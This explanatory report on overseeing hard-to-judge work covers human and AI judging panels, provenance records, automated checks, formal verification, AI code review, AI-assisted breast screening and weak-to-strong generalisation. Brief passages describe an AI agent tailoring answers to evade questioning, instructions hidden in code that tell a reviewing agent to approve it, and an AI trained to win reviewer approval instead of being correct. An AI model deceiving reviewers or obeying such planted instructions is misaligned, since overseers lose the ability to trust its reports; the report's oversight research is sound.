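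Small crowds can match professional fact-checkers at judging the accuracy of news, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026). Voting may work less well for deepfakes. A majority vote of five independent viewers would raise accuracy from 85% to 97% on the easiest face in Bray and colleagues' experiment, but lower it from 30% to 16% on the most misleading one.

### Groups of people judging debates

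Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates between AIs better than individuals do. They took the answers of 216 people and afterwards sorted the people into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read the same debate. A simple vote counted everyone equally, and a weighted vote gave more confident people more influence. Most of the 216 came from two experiments in which people answered alone and then discussed the debate, either with one to three other people or with two AIs that argued for opposite answers. The voting and discussion rows below therefore include many of the same people.

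| Method | Right before the debate | Right after reading it | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion with people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with AIs (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% was between the same groups' votes before and after they read a debate, so although it was statistically significant, it is not the effect of voting. Among the 216 individuals, 20% changed from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. If their mistakes were independent, the simple-vote results imply that individual accuracy was about 45% before the debate and 58% afterwards, also a gain of 13 points. Voting made this gain look larger by lowering the first score, which was below 50%, and raising the second, which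 was above it.

After the debate, weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple vote did, so the advantage could easily be luck. Still, confidence was more informative here than with deepfakes. Across the debate and human-discussion experiments, 61% of the answers people gave after reading a debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

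Voting did not remove errors that group members shared. When most of a group had started with the true general belief about the topic, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time after the debate. When most had started with the false belief, it was right only 44.4% of the time, up from 19.4%.

After people talked with each other for 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy was almost unchanged, but their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. People who talked with the two AIs gained about three points, which could be due to chance. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research in which discussion beat majority voting when one person could prove the answer to the others. Carro and colleagues' participants could not look anything up, so they may have had no way to prove who was right.

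### Panels of AI judges

The results for AI panels come from a more artificial setup. The researchers told some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and one side always had one more judge than the other. Uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels used five models and gave the judges different personal backgrounds.

Debate did not significantly improve the votes of uniform panels, and seven judges were not reliably better than three. Weighted votes of three judges went from 52.5% to 55.3%. When the judges discussed the debate, those in the minority were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answers, whether or not their original answers were right.

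| Panel | Told the true belief, gave up the right answer | Told the false belief, adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 uniform judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The table covers judges who were in the minority after the debate. In uniform panels, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than mistaken ones, though in three-judge panels the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In mixed panels, mistaken minorities yielded more often, but the contrast with uniform panels was clear only in panels of seven.

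Requiring agreement lowered the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels that had been right switched to wrong answers. Discussion without this requirement raised the accuracy of seven mixed judges from 58% to 64%. That gain might come from the different models or from the different backgrounds, because the researchers varied both together. People did not drift toward wrong answers in their discussions, so a team should not assume that human panels behave like these AI ones.

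### Choosing the number of judges

A team can estimate what more judges would add by running a trial on cases with known answers:

1. Each reviewer judges the same cases alone and records a verdict and a confidence rating before any discussion.
2. The team calculates each reviewer's accuracy, separately for flawed and sound cases.
3. It measures how far the reviewers' mistakes overlap.
4. It draws panels of different sizes at random from the recorded verdicts and scores their decisions.

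Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 20% of 200 cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of the cases, or 8 of them. If both are in fact wrong on 20 cases, or 10%, the correlation between their mistakes is

(0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.38

Scoring the random panels gives a better forecast than the formulas, because it includes the cases that mislead most reviewers. It also lets the team compare rules, such as acting on any single objection or waiting for a majority.

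If the overlap is large, the team should look for reviewers with different training or sources of information, or a different AI model. A slightly less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes may add more than another good one who repeats the same mistakes. The team should check its chosen panel on new cases, because a panel picked as the best of many will have done well partly by luck.

The best number of judges varies. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* found that 10 or 11 workers were best in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Adding reviewers would stop helping sooner if they made many of the same mistakes, and specialists cost more.

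In a hypothetical trial, one reviewer is right 80% of the time, a panel of three 85%, and a panel of five 86%. If each reviewer spends five minutes per case, adding two reviewers takes 167 more hours per 1,000 cases. Going from one reviewer to three produces 50 more correct verdicts, or about 3 extra hours per additional correct verdict. Going from three to five produces only 10 more, or about 17 extra hours each, so the team should stop at three unless avoiding one mistake is worth 17 hours of reviewer time.

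## What to use when more human effort will not help

When extra minutes, training and reviewers are no longer worth adding, a team has five options. It can change the evidence that judges see, replace the judgment with a check, let a machine judge, train an AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or let less depend on the judgment. It makes sense to try them in that order. A team can often test new evidence or a new check within weeks, while a machine judge needs a large answer key, and nobody has a dependable way to confirm that an AI's skill has carried over. Letting less depend on the judgment is nearly always possible, but it takes time or means giving up opportunities.

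### Change the evidence

Because a speaker's behaviour reveals so little about whether they are lying, some interviewers compare what people say with facts they already have. Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. Under a method called *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer asks the suspect to describe the whole visit to the shop before mentioning the fingerprints. An innocent person who moved the briefcase will probably say so, while a thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints may deny having been near it.

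In 2006 Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a different mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of suspects correctly, and the others 56%. With only 41 interviewers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 48 points. Even the low end would be more than the four or so points that lie-detection training typically adds.

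A reviewer can question an AI agent in the same way, by asking which files it changed and only then showing it the server's log. The method fails if the reviewer has no independent facts, or if the agent can guess those facts and adjust its answers to match. A contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty, because the agent may have made a mistake.

For pictures and video, the corresponding evidence is a *provenance record*, a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program attaches this record to the file. Later tampering breaks the signature, so a viewer can check the record instead of looking for visual flaws such as mismatched earrings.

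These records are easily lost. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one gave viewers any sign that the video was not real. Records can also be wrong. Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates in 2025 after a user got a camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Most genuine pictures still have no record, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

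For written work, a team can ask for a record of how the AI produced it, including the searches, quotations, data and code. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers benefited from seeing an AI's evidence without its verdict. The record should come from the software that ran the AI, because the AI's own account may repeat the mistakes in the work. It must also be short enough for someone to use.

### Replace the judgment with a check

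A good test settles a question without anyone having to form an opinion. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a woman with no software training who used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and notes. She couldn't usefully read the code, so she relied on tests, reviewing agents and trying out features herself before release. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. To check a test, she had the original failure recreated to see whether it was caught.

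Some of her checks still misled her. Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. For example, if 80 of 100 checks returned a result and 76 passed, such a report would show 95%, even though the outcome of the other 20 was unknown. Another monitor classified slow but legitimate work as a failure and kept triggering an automatic repair, which disrupted the service.

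The study covers one person and one platform, so it can't show that her methods made the software safe. But its failures suggest four questions to ask about any automated check:

- Does it look at the outcome itself, or at something that usually goes with it?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Do missing results show up in the report?
- Could a wrong result set off something harmful?

Sometimes a team can wait to see what happens. Screening programmes do this when they count the cancers that appear between two screenings. Waiting is slow, and it often reveals only what happened to the cases that people approved. It can also be too dangerous, for example when a team must decide whether an AI is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial substitute: testing an AI researcher on projects that people finished after its training data ends. People know the results, but the AI has not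 seen them.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, whereas a test tries only some. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that formal proof suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

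Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries, will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

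This is far more than any human reviewer could establish by reading, but the guarantee is narrow. A library could pass verification and still add up a bill wrongly, unless one of its internal checks covered the total. The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". People don't need to review the proof itself, but they still have to check the definitions and the model, and a mistake in either can make the proof worthless.

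*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list, but the formal requirement is only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, and the proof that it does is valid, but for the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0 instead of 7.

They also measured how much a verifier's approval can leave out. They reproduced a published method for writing verified code and ran it on a standard set of short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those it accepted stated no condition on the result. Only 1.9% had a condition tied to a separately written specification. The published method had not asked for such conditions, so these figures don't show that the programs were wrong, but they do show that a program can be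 "verified" without any check on its result.

Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which ties every proof to a specification. On two other sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some specifications probably missed what the task required, although faulty tests could also explain some of the failures.

A person still has to judge whether the specification correctly describes what the code should do. This is usually less work than reading the code, but it can also be hard. A team can make it easier by testing the specification on answers known to be wrong. If it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, it needs rewriting.

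### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams no longer need people to review every change. He thinks AI agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code more cheaply than colleagues can. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He says human approval becomes a formality when an agent writes the code, because the code looks right and there is too much of it to check. He proposes that other agents review this code and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs and code for which somebody must be legally responsible.

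Some evidence on code review supports Monperrus. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code, and many developers say they can't keep up with reading what agents write. But Monperrus reports no new experiment, and he relies partly on Czerwonka and colleagues' disputed claim that reviews do not find bugs.

He also answers the objection that an agent may approve a defect it doesn't recognise, especially if it belongs to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code. He suggests using several independent agents, training them to admit uncertainty and choosing specialised models for security. Several agents may help less than he hopes, since AI reviewers tend to repeat one another more than people do. Someone could also hide instructions in the code that tell a reviewing agent to approve it, a problem he accepts nobody has fully solved.

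In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed a silent defect were usually confident that the code was right. This weakens another objection, that human reviewers say when they are unsure while an AI may approve silently.

Ferris and Bonilla identify a different difficulty. The woman in their study used reviewing agents but then had to judge what each one had checked and how far to trust its approval. Reviewing agents can do the reading, but somebody still has to find out whether they work.

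His argument is therefore strongest for routine changes with good tests. A team can check whether it holds for its own code by planting 100 defects, having agents review the code, and then asking people to look for whatever the agents missed. If the agents find 90 and people find two more in 200 hours, the team would probably do better to spend those hours on tests or specifications. If people find eight of the remaining ten, the team should keep human review.

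### Let a machine judge where an answer key exists

A machine can take over some of the judging if a team can test it on many cases with known answers. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

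Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which reports the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

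| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. This is a rare case in which a change improved detection and saved effort without causing more false alarms.

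It is less clear how much women benefited. The trial met its goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more in cancers found between screenings. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduced these cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, but they would still raise the share that screening found. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. In November 2026 England announced a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

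Machines may plateau too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Several competing systems also reach nearly the same overall accuracy, which may be close to the limit of what a program can detect in a mammogram.

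A machine that did well in one place can fail in another. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it had only a 63% chance of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Relying on a machine can also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to catch its errors. In one study, doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the drop.

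Deepfake detectors have a harder problem, because the fakes keep changing. The detectors in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiments did well on still faces but not on videos. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that circulated online during 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

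An answer key made with last year's generators can therefore give a team false confidence. The team should test a detector on fakes from current generators before buying it, and repeat the test whenever an important new generator appears. Between tests, a provenance record is safer evidence than a detector's score.

### Train on what people can judge

Some tasks have no answer key, and no check or new evidence can settle the answer. Developers might still train an AI on related tasks that people can judge, and hope that it also does well on the ones they can't. This idea has two main versions. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, the training tasks are easier than the ones people can't judge. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the training tasks may be just as hard, but the supervisor is less capable than the AI and makes mistakes.

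Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the weak-to-strong experiment in 2023, with a weak AI in place of the human supervisor. The weak AI labelled the training examples, and a stronger AI learned from those labels. If the stronger AI simply copied its supervisor, it would be no more accurate. The researchers measured the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

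Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong AI when trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. For example, a student accuracy of 81% recovers 70% of the gap between a supervisor accuracy of 60% and a ceiling of 90%.

In one set of experiments, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. With a method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. In a 2024 study of easy-to-hard generalisation, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

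In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues went further by removing the supervisor and having a model label examples so that its answers were consistent with one another. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct answers and better than training on labels from paid workers. But the method can bring out only ideas that the model already has.

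In 2026 Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents recovered 97% of the gap on their main task, compared with 23% for human researchers. The best method did not clearly improve results when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, because researchers could not have scored the results otherwise. A developer has no known answers for a real task that is hard to supervise. Suppose one AI has learned to give correct answers and another has learned to give answers that reviewers will approve. The two behave differently only on tasks that people judge badly, and on those tasks reviewers would prefer the second AI.

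Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to design experiments to test whether another AI is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to score. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the training may teach the AI little about it. They also give little weight to AI systems' ability to write well, because people can judge writing and so can train AI systems to do it directly.

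Researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict the result, or find better ways to judge the real task, perhaps with debate or decomposition. Meanwhile, a team can practise on tasks that its reviewers find hard but specialists can judge. Success on these tasks is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee success on tasks that specialists can't judge either.

### Let less depend on the judgment

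If none of these options works, a team can still limit the damage from poor judgments, for example by letting reviewers *abstain*, or answer "I can't tell". Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 answers. She feels sure about 700 and is right on 85% of them, but she is right on only half of the other 300. If she abstains on those 300, the accuracy of her verdicts rises from 74.5% to 85%, and a specialist can look at the answers she skipped.

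Abstaining works only if people can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants who were more confident after reading a debate were right more often. When people tried to spot fake faces, their confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy, so abstaining would mostly create extra work. The specialists' time is also limited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire as cases pile up. In one version, 57% of dangerous actions got through when reviewers had to check every case, compared with 42% when they checked about two-thirds.

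Another option is to use coarser grades. Each of the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, but rejected about 85% of those that the other rejected. Such reviewers can identify many papers that don't deserve a place, but they are poor at choosing among the rest. The British Academy has used a similar approach for its small research grants since 2022. Its assessors decide which applications are good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from those. A lottery wastes information if assessors can rank the good applications, so an organisation should first measure how reliably they do it.

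The most important step is to avoid basing a high-stakes decision on a judgment that nobody can trust. The woman in Ferris and Bonilla's study kept patient data out of the coding agents' reach and tried changes on a private copy before approving them, so a mistake in review could do less harm. A team can also start small, keep a way to undo the decision, or require a second kind of evidence. Some decisions, such as whether to release an AI that might be very dangerous, can't be made small or reversible. If such a decision depends on a judgment that stops improving while still unreliable, the safest choice may be to wait.

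### A worked case: an AI-written research report

A city council asks an AI for a report on whether to pay for free tutoring in all 60 of its schools. The report contains 60 statements taken from sources, 40 calculations and 20 conclusions about what the evidence means. A team must decide how to check it. This example uses invented figures and, for simplicity, leaves out chance variation.

The team starts with 40 older AI reports. Specialists have checked their sources and calculations slowly, and later studies have settled their conclusions. The team adds up how reviewers do on these reports when it randomly gives them one hour or three hours for each:

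| Kind of claim | Errors caught (1 hour → 3 hours) | False alarms (1 hour → 3 hours) | d′ (1 hour → 3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from sources | 50% → 80% | 5% → 5% | 1.6 → 2.5 |
| Calculations | 40% → 45% | 5% → 6% | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Conclusions | 30% → 40% | 20% → 29% | 0.3 → 0.3 |

More time helps reviewers a lot when they check the sources. They also catch more errors in the conclusions after three hours, but only because they object to more conclusions overall, including correct ones.

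Next, the team looks for the causes. The reports give the results of calculations without the working. Reviewers who also receive the spreadsheets catch 90% of the calculation errors, so the others were missing evidence. For errors in the conclusions, training the reviewers is unlikely to help much, because specialists who read the same reports reach a d′ of only 0.4. Reviewers also repeat 90% of their verdicts on a second reading, so a larger panel would have few random slips to cancel out.

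The team then chooses a remedy for each kind of claim. To check the sources, it uses a program that shows each statement beside the passage it cites. On new test reports, reviewers with this program catch 85% of the errors in one hour. To check the calculations, the team has the AI provide its code and data, and a separate program reruns everything and compares the results. This catches 95% of the errors, although a reviewer still has to check that each calculation answers the right question.

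The team finds no such remedy for the conclusions. There is no further evidence to show the reviewers, and the conclusions can only be checked over time. An AI judge does no better than the specialists on conclusions that later studies have settled. So the team advises the council not to base the whole decision on the report.

Suppose the new report contains 15 errors. The table shows how many the team can expect to catch:

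| Where the errors are | One hour | Three hours | One hour with the new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (6 errors) | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Calculations (4 errors) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Conclusions (5 errors) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All (15 errors) | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

The new tools catch more errors than two extra hours would, but three or four wrong conclusions probably remain. The council therefore pays for tutoring in 10 schools chosen at random. A year later, it compares their exam results with those of the other 50. If the report was wrong about tutoring, the council will have paid for it in 10 schools instead of 60.
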